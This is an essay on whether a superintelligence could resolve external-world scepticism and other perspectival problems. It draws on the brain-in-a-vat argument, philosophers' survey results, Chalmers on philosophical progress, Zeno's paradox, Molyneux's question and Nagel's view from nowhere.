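# Would greater intelligence resolve scepticism about the external world and other perspectival philosophical problems?

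## The sceptical argument and the question

External-world scepticism is the claim that nobody knows, or has reason to believe, anything about a world outside their own mind. Comesaña and Klein (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, contrast it with a concession most people would make, that they do not know whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. The external-world sceptic says that they also do not know whether it is sunny outside or whether they have hands. On this view, a person can know only about her own mind, for example that she seems to see a hand. Comesaña and Klein call this position Cartesian. They distinguish it from Humean scepticism, which covers only conclusions drawn from experience by non-deductive reasoning, such as that the sun will come out tomorrow, and from Pyrrhonian scepticism, on which nobody knows even how things seem to them.

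Arguments for external-world scepticism usually begin with a sceptical hypothesis, a scenario in which experience is just as it is now but most beliefs about the world are false. René Descartes gave the most famous one in his *Meditations* (1641), where he imagined an evil demon that could deceive anyone about almost anything. Rebus Community's textbook chapter *Skepticism* describes a dream scenario, in which a whole life has been a single dream with no gaps or contradictions to reveal it. Recent philosophers mostly use a brain in a vat. *Contextualism and the Problem of the External World* (2014) gives the standard description, in which a disembodied brain floats in nutrient fluid and electrochemical stimulation gives it the same experiences an ordinary person is having now.

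The vat scenario has the technical advantage of keeping the argument short, because a brain in a vat that believes it has hands is wrong. By contrast, somebody who dreams that she has hands normally does have them, so her belief is true even though dreaming it does not give her knowledge. Descartes' demon, as Comesaña and Klein remark, could even place a pair of unattached hands in front of his bodiless victim.

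### Two forms of the argument

Black (2002), in *A Moorean Response to Brain-in-a-Vat Skepticism*, calls the best-known form the Argument from Ignorance. With his second premise turned round, it goes:

1. I do not know that I am not a brain in a vat.
2. If I do not know that I am not a brain in a vat, I do not know that I have hands.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. The belief that one has hands is only an example. The same argument can be made against almost any belief about the world, because there is a version of the vat story in which that belief is false.

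The sceptic supports premise 1 by comparing a woman who has an ordinary body with a brain in a vat whose experiences match hers at every moment. The brain believes that it is not in a vat, but does not know it. The woman believes the same about herself, based on the same experiences. The sceptic argues that if those experiences are the only evidence either of them has, the woman does not know it either. Comesaña and Klein describe this as a symmetry between the good case (the woman) and the bad case (the brain). They add that critics can challenge every step of the argument, but that many philosophers still take it seriously.

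Premise 2 uses the entailment principle: if you know one thing, and know that it entails a second, you are in a position to know the second. (Philosophers usually call this epistemic closure. Comesaña and Klein use "Entailment Principle" for a different claim, about what can justify disbelieving a proposition.) The woman knows that having hands entails not being a handless brain in a vat. So if she knows that she has hands, she is in a position to know that she is not such a brain. It follows that if she is not in a position to know this, she does not know that she has hands.

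Premise 1 is only that I do not know, which leaves a small gap, because people are in a position to know many things they have never thought about. The sceptic closes the gap by strengthening the premise. *Ignorance and knowledge*, a paper on one of the replies to scepticism, has "cannot know" where Black has "don't know".

It is disputed whether the entailment principle is true, because not every property passes from a proposition to whatever it entails. Truth does, but surprise does not. In Comesaña and Klein's example, it may be surprising that Tomás is taller than his father, but not that he is taller than someone. One of the main points in dispute is whether knowledge behaves like truth or like surprise. The principle requires the thinker to know that one proposition entails the other, because some logical consequences are too complicated for anyone to parse. The sceptic can accept this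 requirement without weakening the argument, because a child can see that someone with hands is not a handless brain. Greater intelligence would let a thinker see more consequences, but this would not help them escape the argument, which depends only on that obvious one.

Saying that knowledge does not require certainty does not help much either. Comesaña and Klein observe that one can restate the principle for any degree of justification, even mere plausibility, so that a person has at least as much support for what a claim entails as she has for the claim itself. Probabilities obey the same rule. Every situation in which the woman has hands is one in which she is not a handless brain, so if she is 99 per cent confident that she has hands, she must be at least 99 per cent confident that she is not such a brain. The sceptic will then ask what justifies her confidence that she has hands.

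*Contextualism and the Problem of the External World* presents the same material as three claims that each look acceptable but cannot all be true: I know that I have hands, the entailment principle holds, and I do not know that I am not a brain in a vat. Sceptics give up the first claim. Most of their opponents want to keep it, so they have to say what is wrong with the second or the third.

The other form of the argument does without the entailment principle and starts from evidence:

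1. My evidence about the world is my experience, which would be exactly the same if I were a brain in a vat.
2. If my evidence fits two incompatible hypotheses equally well, it gives me no more reason to believe one than the other.
3. So my evidence gives me no more reason to believe in the ordinary world than in the vat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* gives a short version of the argument: people do not know that trees are green, because their evidence is often just what it would be in a vat world where that is false.

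The sceptical argument requires the evidence to support the vat and the ordinary world equally. The Rebus Community chapter defines sceptical hypotheses as compatible with all possible evidence, but compatibility is not enough. Ten heads in a row are compatible with both a fair coin and a two-headed one, yet they favour the two-headed coin by about a thousand to one. The sceptic needs the stronger claim that the vat and the ordinary world are empirically equivalent hypotheses, meaning that they give the same probability to every possible observation. The sceptic can ensure this by stipulating that the vat's stimulation copies ordinary experience exactly.

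An answer to one form of the sceptical argument may not answer the other. Refuting the entailment principle would defeat the Argument from Ignorance but not the argument from equal evidence. However, the conclusion of the argument from equal evidence is only about what evidence can do, so a person might still have a reason to believe in the ordinary world that does not come from evidence. It is hard to say what such a reason could be.

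### What philosophers believe

Few philosophers accept the sceptic's conclusion. In 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, surveyed the members of 99 leading departments, most of them in the English-speaking analytic tradition. Just under half of the 2,000 or so recipients replied. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) reports that 82 per cent accepted or leaned towards non-sceptical realism, the view that the external world exists and that people know things about it. Another 5 per cent favoured scepticism, 4 per cent favoured idealism (roughly, the view that reality is fundamentally mental), and 9 per cent gave some other answer. This was the only one of the survey's thirty questions on which any view had more than 80 per cent.

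The 2020 results look similar. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 79.5 per cent of the 1,764 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards non-sceptical realism, 5.4 per cent scepticism and 6.6 per cent idealism. PhilPapers advises against reading the small differences from 2009 as a trend, because the later survey went to a different population.

Chalmers nonetheless calls the 2009 consensus somewhat misleading, because the biggest question is arguably how people know about the external world. The 2020 PhilPapers survey supports his view. It also asked which response to external-world scepticism is strongest, and 931 philosophers answered.

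| Response | The idea in brief | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Belief in the world has practical grounds | 22.8% |
| Abductive | The ordinary world is the best explanation of experience | 22.1% |
| Epistemic externalist | Knowledge can depend on facts the knower cannot check from inside, such as the reliability of the senses | 18.9% |
| Dogmatist | Perceptual experience justifies belief directly | 13.4% |
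| Contextualist | What counts as "knowing" varies with the conversation | 10.7% |
| Semantic externalist | A brain in a vat could not mean by "vat" what other people mean | 8.4% |

Respondents could endorse more than one response. The pragmatic response was also the most popular sole choice, chosen by 18 per cent of those who answered, while over a quarter either endorsed several responses or gave an answer outside the list. So about four in five philosophers agree that people know of a real world, but fewer than one in four support any one account of what is wrong with the sceptical argument.

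Tőzsér (2023), in *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge*, tries to list everything that philosophers agree on, and comes up with trifles, "if … then" statements, conceptual distinctions, the known strengths and weaknesses of theories, and a few refutations. He counts the question of whether perception gives direct access to a reality independent of the mind among the unsolved problems. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Koethe observes in *Skepticism, Knowledge, and Forms of Reasoning* that sceptical arguments have resisted refutation for over two thousand years.

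A survey of philosophers cannot show that the majority is right. It does show that the open question is how to answer the sceptical argument, since philosophers largely agree about the external world itself.

### What greater intelligence might add

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. If one told us that the external world exists, most philosophers would already agree. It would be more useful for it to show either where the sceptic's argument goes wrong or that the argument is sound. The question is whether it could do either.

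Chalmers takes seriously the hope that greater intelligence could resolve these problems. He observes that philosophical arguments almost always contain a premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much, so they lead to more sophisticated disagreement, whereas proofs and experiments lead to consensus. He compares this to a key that does not fit a lock. The fault may lie in the key, which is human psychology, or in the lock, because the problems may be hard for any mind. Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen, for instance, hold that people are not clever enough for the big questions. If the fault is in human psychology, Chalmers suggests, artificial beings that design still more intelligent successors might eventually produce a mind that can answer those questions.

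Chalmers leans cautiously towards the view that philosophical problems remain unsolved because our reasoning is limited. He has argued elsewhere that someone who knew all the fundamental empirical truths and reasoned ideally could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. He concedes that if this thesis is false, even a community of ideal reasoners might never agree.

The problems most likely to resist greater intelligence are perspectival ones, which depend on the thinker's point of view, place in the world or starting assumptions, and not only on a lack of facts or reasoning power. "Perspectival" can mean three things here, and scepticism arguably fits all three. This division is a convenient way to sort the arguments, not an established taxonomy.

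A problem may arise from having a point of view at all. The usual reference is Thomas Nagel's contrast between the subjective standpoint, from which one particular subject sees the world, and the objective standpoint, from which the world is described with that subject as just one of its contents. On this reading, the sceptic has noticed that every possible thinker must start from how things appear to it and work out from that what the world is like. A superintelligence would do more with its appearances than a human being does, but it would still have to start from them.

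A different kind of problem comes from not knowing one's place in the world. A traveller can have a perfect map and still be lost, because the map doesn't show where she is standing. Suppose there were a complete description of a universe that contains both the woman from the earlier comparison and the brain whose experiences match hers. Somebody with those experiences could read and believe all of it and still be unable to tell which of the two she is. She would be in doubt only about her own position in the world, not about the external world in general. She lacks a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like.

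Lastly, a problem may depend on starting assumptions that reasoning cannot supply. David Hume's argument about induction is the classic case. In Comesaña and Klein's reconstruction, every inference from past experience to the future assumes that what we have not yet experienced will resemble what we have. Deduction cannot establish that assumption, because deduction from logic alone yields only necessary truths, and nature might have been irregular. Past experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past experience already assumes it. Some philosophers think this circularity is harmless, and others think that pure reason can establish the assumption. If Hume is right, though, a thinker with a million times our data could not establish it either.

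The argument from equal evidence is similar. If no observation favours the ordinary world over the vat, then whatever favours it must be in the prior, the probability that a thinker gives to each hypothesis before considering the evidence. The dispute is then over whether a rational thinker must have a prior that favours the ordinary world or is merely permitted to have one.

It makes a practical difference which of these is at work. If a problem comes with every point of view, a new thinker inherits it on arrival. A lost traveller may need only one landmark. Where the trouble lies in starting assumptions, everything depends on whether some assumptions are more reasonable than others, which is itself something that a better reasoner might discover. And a problem that merely looks perspectival may turn out to rest on a bad premise or a human limitation, in which case greater intelligence could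 settle it outright. For any given problem, the questions to ask are these, in order:

1. What kind of greater intelligence is on offer, and what would count as a solution?
2. Does the problem come with having any point of view whatever?
3. Does it come from limits that are peculiar to human minds?
4. Do the rival answers predict different evidence, and if so, could more data or computing power tell them apart?
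5. Would a thinker who knew everything about the world still not know who, where or when it is?
6. Does the argument that creates the problem contain a mistake?
7. Does an AI system have evidence of its own that bears on the answer?
8. If a more intelligent system offers a solution, can anyone less intelligent check it?

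## Kinds of intelligence and kinds of solution

A more intelligent mind might think faster than people do, remember more, work alongside many copies of itself, reason better, form new concepts, or have senses that people lack. Each of these could help with a different sort of problem, and some may not help with scepticism. The kind of solution sought also matters, because proving to a sceptic that she has hands is much harder than explaining where her argument goes wrong.

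### What a superintelligence might have more of

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. Adding members or organising them better can improve it, and it is especially good at tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, even if it is no faster than a human mind.

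Extra memory has much the same effect as extra speed, because a person with a good library can look up what they have forgotten, and a better memory would save them that time. New concepts count as an improvement in quality. New senses do not fit any of Bostrom's three forms, because they supply more information rather than a better way of using it.

If human philosophers would find the mistake in the sceptic's argument after another thousand years of work, a community of similar minds running ten thousand times as fast would find it in about five weeks. But speed alone will not help if human philosophers would never find it. Adding more thinkers has a similar limit. A thousand mathematicians can share out the thousand cases of a long proof, but the question of whether the entailment principle is true cannot be divided like this. The additional thinkers could each try a different reply to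 the sceptic, as philosophers already do.

Quality of intelligence may not really differ from speed. With enough time and paper, a clerk could carry out every step of any computation by hand, so the clerk could eventually do anything that a superintelligence running on a computer does. But the clerk could write out a correct answer to the sceptic without understanding it, so understanding why the sceptic is wrong takes more than carrying out the steps.

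Chalmers thinks that the best philosophers seem to disagree with each other about as much as other philosophers do, although one might expect them to agree more if better reasoning helped with philosophy. In *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement*, Daly (2016) discusses an example from Peter van Inwagen. According to one argument about free will, if our actions result from the laws of nature and events centuries ago, and we are responsible for neither, then our actions are not free. David Lewis, one of the most gifted philosophers of the last century, fully understood this argument and rejected it. Van Inwagen, Carl Ginet and David Wiggins disagreed with him, and Daly suggests that on this issue they are collectively as clever as Lewis was.

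This is only weak evidence that intelligence does not help, because the range of human ability may be narrow. The brightest child in a class of six-year-olds cannot do calculus either, but that does not show that intelligence makes no difference to calculus.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale runs from less to more intelligent, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. One scoring system might give a machine 3.56 for general intelligence, while an equally plausible one gives it a very different score.

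Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the typical human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with occasional errors that hardly any human would make. For instance, a usually reliable image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They regard this as a blind spot, like human susceptibility to optical illusions, and say it does not show a general lack of intelligence. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result on one kind of test does not show other kinds of ability.

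Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument leaves superintelligence possible. A system that outperformed people at nearly everything would rank above them on nearly any weighting of the tasks, so the ranking wouldn't require a single scale. But they think such a system is unlikely, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI systems are built so differently from brains. If they are right, a system that proves difficult theorems might be no better than a good graduate student at judging a premise about knowledge. Finding out would require testing it on philosophy, which in turn requires a standard of success.

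### Proof and diagnosis

The ideal solution would be a proof from premises that the sceptic already accepts, but the sceptic accepts very little. Suppose that she grants only the laws of logic and the facts about how things seem. Recall the woman with an ordinary body and the brain in a vat whose experiences match hers. Everything the sceptic grants about the woman is equally true of the brain. True premises cannot lead to a false conclusion in a valid argument. So if the woman could prove from these premises that she has hands, the brain could use the same proof to show that it has hands, which it does not. It follows that there is no such proof, and a superintelligence could not find one. (A semantic externalist would reply that "hands" means something different when the brain uses it, so the brain's conclusion may be true.)

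It might still be possible to prove the weaker claim that anyone with those experiences would be reasonable to believe they have hands, since this could be true of the brain as well.

One can also relax the requirement that the sceptic be convinced. Chalmers reports that van Inwagen counts an argument as successful if it would persuade ideal reasoners who start out undecided and hear the best possible opponent respond to it. An undecided audience may accept premises that a committed sceptic would refuse.

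A different kind of solution is a diagnosis, which identifies the false premise or bad inference in the sceptic's argument and explains why it looked right. The sceptic does not have to agree with it. Philosophers have some reason for optimism about finding one, because they are better at refuting specific claims than at establishing general ones. Chalmers ran an informal internet survey asking for arguments that nearly all philosophers regard as establishing their conclusions. Most suggestions were arguments against a fairly specific view. One was Edmund Gettier's refutation of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. A person who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, but does not know the time.

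The entailment principle is a fairly specific claim too, so a clear enough counterexample might refute it in the same way. But most of the popular replies to scepticism are already diagnoses, and none has won general agreement.

### Convergence on the truth

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers measures progress by whether experts come to agree on the truth. He takes a field's big questions at the start of some period, finds the most popular answers at the end, and asks how much agreement on those answers has grown. He calls the growth large if it matches what mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology achieved on their big questions in the same period. The answers must also be true, because a community can converge on a mistake.

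Chalmers suggests Krippendorff's alpha as one measure of agreement. It is defined as 1 − (Dₒ/Dₑ), where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. He would rescale it so that a rise in agreement from 79 to 99 per cent counts for more than a rise from 40 to 60 per cent.

Nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809 or 1909, so Chalmers makes a rougher comparison with mathematics. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 unsolved problems, of which mathematicians have clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, which begins by asking whether there is really a table in front of him. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Russell's book, and they have come close on almost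 none.

By this measure, it is not yet evidence of progress that about four in five philosophers believe in a knowable external world. If just as many believed in it in 1809, agreement has not grown. Agreement also does not answer the sceptic. If a superintelligence talked the remaining fifth of philosophers into realism, the sceptic's argument would be as strong as before. A problem can also have a good solution that some experts reject. Daly mentions Leopold Kronecker, who rejected Georg Cantor's work on infinity although it was a tremendous advance.

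Chalmers considers seven explanations for why philosophers have converged so little, and each suggests a different remedy. The right-hand column is inferred from his explanations and is not his own.

| Explanation | What it says | What might help if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary speciation | Once people can settle a question, it leaves philosophy and becomes part of a science | Any method that settles questions, although philosophy would not get the credit |
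| Anti-realism | Some questions have no objectively true answer | At most, a demonstration that there is no answer |
| Verbal disputes | The two sides use key words in different senses | Clearer concepts and more careful reasoning |
| Distance from data | Philosophical claims are remote from anything people observe | New evidence, or better ways to draw conclusions from it |
| Sociology | Training, loyalties and careers keep views alive | Thinkers with different incentives, or a better organised community |
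| Psychology | Something about human minds hides the answers | Better reasoning or new concepts |
| Evolution | Natural selection did not favour philosophical ability | The same as for psychology |

Chalmers thinks that all seven explanations may be partly right, but that together they still do not explain enough. The human genome project succeeded while the mind–body problem remains open, and he finds it hard to believe that the difference is merely sociological. Distance from data is not unique to philosophy, since scientists also have theories about the distant past and the very small. He says we still lack an account of which features of philosophical questions make them so hard to agree on.

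Daly blames philosophers' methods and ambitions. Philosophers can use the methods that led them to a conclusion to question its premises, so an argument about the conclusion becomes an argument about a premise, and then about the premises behind that one. Other disciplines avoid this by agreeing to take some things for granted, but philosophers do not, because they want the most basic justification there is. Daly doubts that a new method would help much, because philosophers would argue about whether it was reliable. They would presumably do the same with a method invented by a superintelligence.

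Convergence may also be the wrong thing to want. Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, imagines two communities of philosophers, both as large and long-lived as you like. In one, nearly everybody agrees on the central questions. They might all be contextualists about scepticism, for example, and argue only about which version to prefer. In the other, philosophers defend every position imaginable and no consensus lasts. Helton finds it obvious that something is wrong with the first community, although she does not claim to know what, and she thinks the second might be flourishing.

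I am not the only kind of reader she has to persuade: many people do not share this intuition.

Helton acknowledges this and offers a second argument that does not depend on the intuition. Even people who do not share it, she argues, should find it extremely hard to imagine how philosophers using anything like today's methods could reach agreement and still be doing philosophy ideally. She concludes that either agreement is a sign that a philosophical community has gone wrong, or today's methods are so crude that no amount of work with them could produce philosophical knowledge. The second possibility should appeal to people who place their hopes in superintelligence, since it suggests that better methods might succeed.

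### A menu of positions

David Lewis set a more modest goal. In the introduction to his *Philosophical Papers* (1983), he wrote that philosophical theories are hardly ever refuted conclusively. A theory can survive an objection if its defenders accept something unwelcome, and philosophers can assess how unwelcome it is.

Beebee's *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy* (2018) illustrates this with a dialogue by David and Stephanie Lewis. Argle thinks that holes are material objects, and Bargle does not. They come to agree about what Argle's theory gains in economy and loses in common sense, but not about whether the gain outweighs the loss.

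Beebee proposes that philosophers stop aiming to know the answers and instead find out which sets of opinions fit together and withstand criticism. Each philosopher can then settle on one of these sets, which she calls "equilibria". She calls the view equilibrism. One reason she gives is that philosophers have no agreed way to weigh simplicity against common sense, and no reason to think that their own way leads to the truth. The other is that equally able and well-informed philosophers disagree.

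This doubt about philosophy differs from doubt about the external world. Beebee compares two visitors to a zoo. One only points out that the zebra could be a painted mule. The other has evidence that it is a painted mule, including reports that the zoo is short of money and disguises cheap animals as expensive ones. You might be entitled to ignore the first visitor, who resembles the external-world sceptic, but not the second, who resembles a philosophical opponent with reasons for her view.

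For scepticism, Lewis's goal would be a complete list of replies with the unwelcome consequences of each. Someone who rejects the entailment principle, for example, must say that the woman knows she has hands, and knows that this rules out her being a handless brain, but may be in no position to know that she is not one. Contextualists must accept that she can stop counting as "knowing" that she has hands although her evidence has not changed. A superintelligence could probably make such a list much more complete, with a good deal of help from its speed and memory, but the reader would still have to choose among the replies.

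Stoljar, in *Realism v Equilibrism about Philosophy*, replies that philosophers should aim at the truth, as other inquirers do. He argues that philosophical claims are too closely connected with ordinary ones to be treated differently. His example is the theory that pain is an illusion. If you are in pain, the theory is false, so it would be odd to let you believe that you are in pain but not that the theory is false. Similarly, it would be odd to let the woman believe that she has hands but not that there is an external world.

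Stoljar also reconstructs an argument for equilibrism that bears on what a superintelligence could achieve. In it, two people have all the possible evidence and arguments on a philosophical question and still disagree. The argument is that neither of them can rationally believe their own answer, and that nobody with less to go on can rationally believe one either. The philosopher Richard Cartwright denied that this could happen, because any remaining disagreement would mean there was more philosophy to do. Lewis thought that it could happen, but that each side could reasonably keep its belief, which is why Stoljar denies that Lewis was an equilibrist. Two superintelligences that disagreed about scepticism would therefore have missed something if Cartwright is right, but not necessarily if Lewis is.

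### Two problems that moved

In the fifth century BC, Zeno of Elea argued that motion is impossible. In his best-known paradox, Achilles races a tortoise that has a head start. By the time Achilles reaches the tortoise's starting point, the tortoise has moved a little further. By the time he reaches its new position, it has moved again, and so on without end. Achilles has infinitely many stages to complete, so it seems he can never catch up.

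Suppose Achilles runs at 10 metres a second, the tortoise manages 1 metre a second, and the head start is 90 metres. The first stage takes 9 seconds, the second 0.9 seconds, the third 0.09 seconds, and so on. After *n* stages the total is 10 − 10/10ⁿ seconds, which is always less than 10. In the nineteenth century, Augustin-Louis Cauchy, Karl Weierstrass and other mathematicians precisely defined the sum of an infinite series. A number is the sum if, however small a margin you name, the running total eventually comes within that margin of the number and stays there. By this definition the stages add up to exactly 10 seconds, at which point Achilles and the tortoise are both 100 metres from his starting line. The paradox depends on the false assumption that infinitely many stages must take infinitely long.

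Nobody needed this mathematics to know that Achilles would catch the tortoise. As Daly remarks, the ancient Greeks would not have been entitled to disbelieve their eyes just because Zeno was a better philosopher. People agreed that his conclusion was false more than two thousand years before anyone could say precisely what was wrong with the argument, though Aristotle had part of the answer.

The mathematics still does not explain how anyone can finish a series of tasks with no last member. In 1954 James Thomson imagined a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely many times in two minutes, and asked whether it would be on or off at the end. The answer cannot be worked out from the sum of the series. Chalmers observes that a formal result almost always needs a further premise to settle a philosophical question. Here the premise is that completing the run is nothing more than completing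 every stage of it, which most people are happy to accept.

Solving Zeno's paradox required a new concept. A mind that only added the stages one at a time, however fast, would get closer and closer to 10 seconds but would never have a reason to say that the total was 10. But humans eventually found the concept, so a faster community of human-like minds could have found it sooner.

In 1688 William Molyneux asked John Locke in a letter whether someone born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch could also tell them apart by sight if suddenly able to see. The answer to Molyneux's question depends on whether people have to learn which sights go with which sensations of touch.

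Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2011), in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*, tested this in people born blind who had just had surgery to restore their sight. The patients came through Project Prakash, which treats curable blindness in Indian children. They were in late childhood or adolescence, according to Medical Xpress (2011). Each felt an object and then tried to pick out the same object by sight from a pair, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers used each pair only once in each condition and chose at random which member was the match. To keep poor eyesight from explaining a failure, they used large forms on a plain white background. At a distance of 30 centimetres these took up 6 to 20 degrees of the visual field, which makes them about 3 to 11 centimetres across.

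The patients could not immediately match what they saw to what they had felt, but they learned to do so within days. On the later test they answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time, according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*. The neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone thought this was too quick for the brain to have rewired much.

The result suggests that the answer to Molyneux's question is no, but the patients may have failed because they could not yet see three-dimensional shapes well enough to recognise them from different angles. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about whether sight and touch are connected from birth. A modified experiment could test this explanation.

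Three centuries of argument had not settled the matter because the philosophers lacked an observation. A brilliant reasoner might have predicted the result from a detailed knowledge of how brains develop, but that knowledge would also have come from observation. The patients needed only a new sense and a few days' practice using it with touch.

Scepticism is more like Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise than like Molyneux's question. Most people are already confident that the sceptic is wrong and want to know where the argument fails. A new concept or a better piece of reasoning might show them, as the theory of limits did with Zeno's argument. A new sense would not help in the same way, because the sceptic stipulates that the brain's experiences match the woman's, and this would include any experiences the new sense provided.

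## Problems that come with having a point of view

If the sceptic's doubt comes with having a point of view, better reasoning will not help, because every reasoner has one. Nagel set out this idea in his essay "Subjective and Objective" (1979), in lectures the same year, and at greatest length in a 1986 book.

### Stepping back

Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, describes objectivity as a method of understanding. To get a more objective view of something, a thinker steps back from her present view and forms a new one that covers both the old view and its relation to the world. The old view then counts as an appearance, which she can use the new view to confirm or correct. She can then repeat the process with the new view.

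On Nagel's account, people reached the physical picture of the world in three steps. First, they noticed that they perceive things because things act on their bodies. Next, they reasoned that whatever causes a perception also affects other objects and can exist when nobody perceives it, so it need not be the way it appears. Then they tried to describe that cause without mentioning how it looks, feels or smells to any kind of perceiver.

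Dietrich (2023), in *Why Philosophy Makes No Progress*, illustrates the same process with a woman called Bif, who sees a red square. At first she has only a private experience. She then steps back and takes the square to be an object that causes the experience and that other people can see too. She steps back again and describes it as something that reflects light with wavelengths between 630 and 750 nanometres and absorbs the rest. A creature without eyes could understand that description if it could follow the mathematics.

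Bif learns something at each step, but she also has to admit that her previous view depended partly on her. Nagel (1986), in *The view from nowhere*, opens his chapter on knowledge with scepticism, and draws the sceptical consequence from this admission. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. How things appear to me depends partly on how I am made, so I should not accept appearances uncritically.
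2. To correct for this, I form a wider picture that includes me and explains why things appear to me as they do.
3. I formed the wider picture with my own faculties, so it also depends partly on how I am made.
4. My reason for doubting the first appearances is therefore a reason for doubting the wider picture.
5. I can step back again, but I will then be relying on faculties that I have not yet examined.

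Nagel compares stepping back from one's own point of view to looking through a lens. However often the thinker steps back, some part of her stays behind the lens and shapes what she sees. He treats the "view from nowhere" as something to aim at, but he does not think anyone can reach it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's (2019) summary of his position, this is because people cannot detach themselves completely from their own natures.

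On this account, scepticism and science have a common origin. Sedivy's *Nagel* (2009) quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that objective knowledge and scepticism are "products of one capacity". Someone who could not step back from her own view would never discover wavelengths or wonder about Descartes' demon. Alan Thomas, in a book on Nagel's philosophy, says that Nagel considers scepticism irrefutable but thinks it reveals something true about our ability to get beyond our own point of view.

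Nagel divides theories of knowledge into sceptical, reductive and heroic ones. Sceptical theories say that our beliefs about the world go further than our grounds for them can support. Reductive theories reinterpret those beliefs so that our grounds can support them, for example by holding that talk about the world means nothing beyond what people could in principle verify. Heroic theories accept that our beliefs go further than our grounds and try to justify them anyway. Descartes' theory is heroic, because he tried to prove that a non-deceiving God exists and guarantees our clearest ideas. Nagel rejects reductive theories because he thinks reality may extend beyond anything we can conceive. If he is right, a superintelligence would need a successful heroic theory to refute the sceptic, which Descartes failed to provide.

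Nagel holds that people are contained in the world, and that this implies nothing specific about how appearances relate to reality, except that we and our inner lives are part of reality. Sedivy questions this, asking whether people might instead be integral parts of the world, so that understanding their relation to it would reveal more about both. That would weaken the argument for doubt. If eyes are the way they are because of the light and objects around them, then the fact that my view depends on my eyes is no reason to think it is cut off from those objects.

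### Why a more intelligent thinker faces the same question

Nothing in the five steps depends on being human. *A Passion for the Beyond*, the philosopher Bernard Williams's review of the 1986 book, quotes Nagel's statement that the problem "faces every creature" able to transcend its own point of view.

A superintelligence might have a complete theory of its own sensors and circuits, much better than any neurologist's theory of the brain, which it could use to find and correct many errors. But it would have reached that theory by using those same sensors and circuits. If somebody had fed it simulated data from the start, it could have developed an equally impressive theory describing circuits it does not have.

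It would not help much for the superintelligence to have a copy of itself check the theory, because the copy would have the same design and data and would probably make the same mistakes. A system with a different design would be a better check, but the superintelligence would still learn of that system's verdict through its own inputs, whose reliability the sceptic questions.

When discussing minds in the lectures, Nagel says that an objective conception of reality faces limits that "could not be overcome by any objective intelligence, however powerful". He means that a detached description must leave out part of what experience is like for the creature that has it. Physics is his main example of detachment succeeding, so the remark gives no reason to think that a powerful intelligence could not answer the sceptic about the physical world. Any reason to think so has to come from the argument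 about the lens.

A thinker cannot certify all of its own faculties from outside, however intelligent it is. It is less clear that this gives the thinker reason to doubt them. A thermometer's reading depends on how the thermometer is made, but if it is well made the reading also depends on the temperature. People stopped trusting some appearances because they found particular faults in them. A straight stick looks bent in water, for example. The theory of refraction explains why, and nobody has found a similar fault in that theory. Our wider picture of the world shares only the lack of a guarantee with those appearances, and plenty of reasonable beliefs have no guarantee.

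### Dietrich's five problems

Dietrich goes further than Nagel and argues that some philosophical problems are unsolvable, which is why philosophers have made no progress on them. He takes five problems from Nagel's essay and finds the same clash in each.

| Problem | From the subjective standpoint | From the objective standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of life | My life matters to me and to the people in it | The sun will one day consume the Earth, and nothing anyone did will matter |
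| Free will and moral responsibility | I decide what to do, and can deserve blame for it | My actions are part of a chain of causes that began before there was any life, so nobody really does anything |
| Personal identity | One self has all my experiences, early and late | There are only physical and mental continuities, and these leave open whether the self is the same |
| Mind and body | Sugar tastes like this, and the sky looks like this | There are brains, with properties that anyone can measure |
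| Ethics | I may live my own life without justifying every step by the general good | What matters is how my actions affect everyone |

He says each problem has the form "X from the subjective standpoint, not-X from the objective one". The two claims cannot both be true. One might try to resolve the contradiction by reducing one standpoint to the other, or by holding that the objective standpoint is always right.

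Two of Dietrich's three reasons why the objective standpoint cannot stand alone concern knowledge. One is that experience gives us knowledge. Someone who experiences a red square cannot be wrong about having that experience, even if she is hallucinating, so discarding the subjective standpoint means discarding truths of this sort. The other is that knowing something feels like something. When a person thinks about the fact that 2 + 2 = 4, she has a feeling of knowing it, and Dietrich thinks this feeling is how she can tell that she knows.

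His third reason is that the two standpoints contain each other. Someone who views a thing objectively still experiences it, but as a perceiver whose identifying details no longer matter. And Bif's most private experience is an objective fact, since she really is having it. A purely objective view would therefore be as impossible as a square without corners. The subjective standpoint can't be reduced to the objective one for the same reasons, if "reducing" means getting rid of it.

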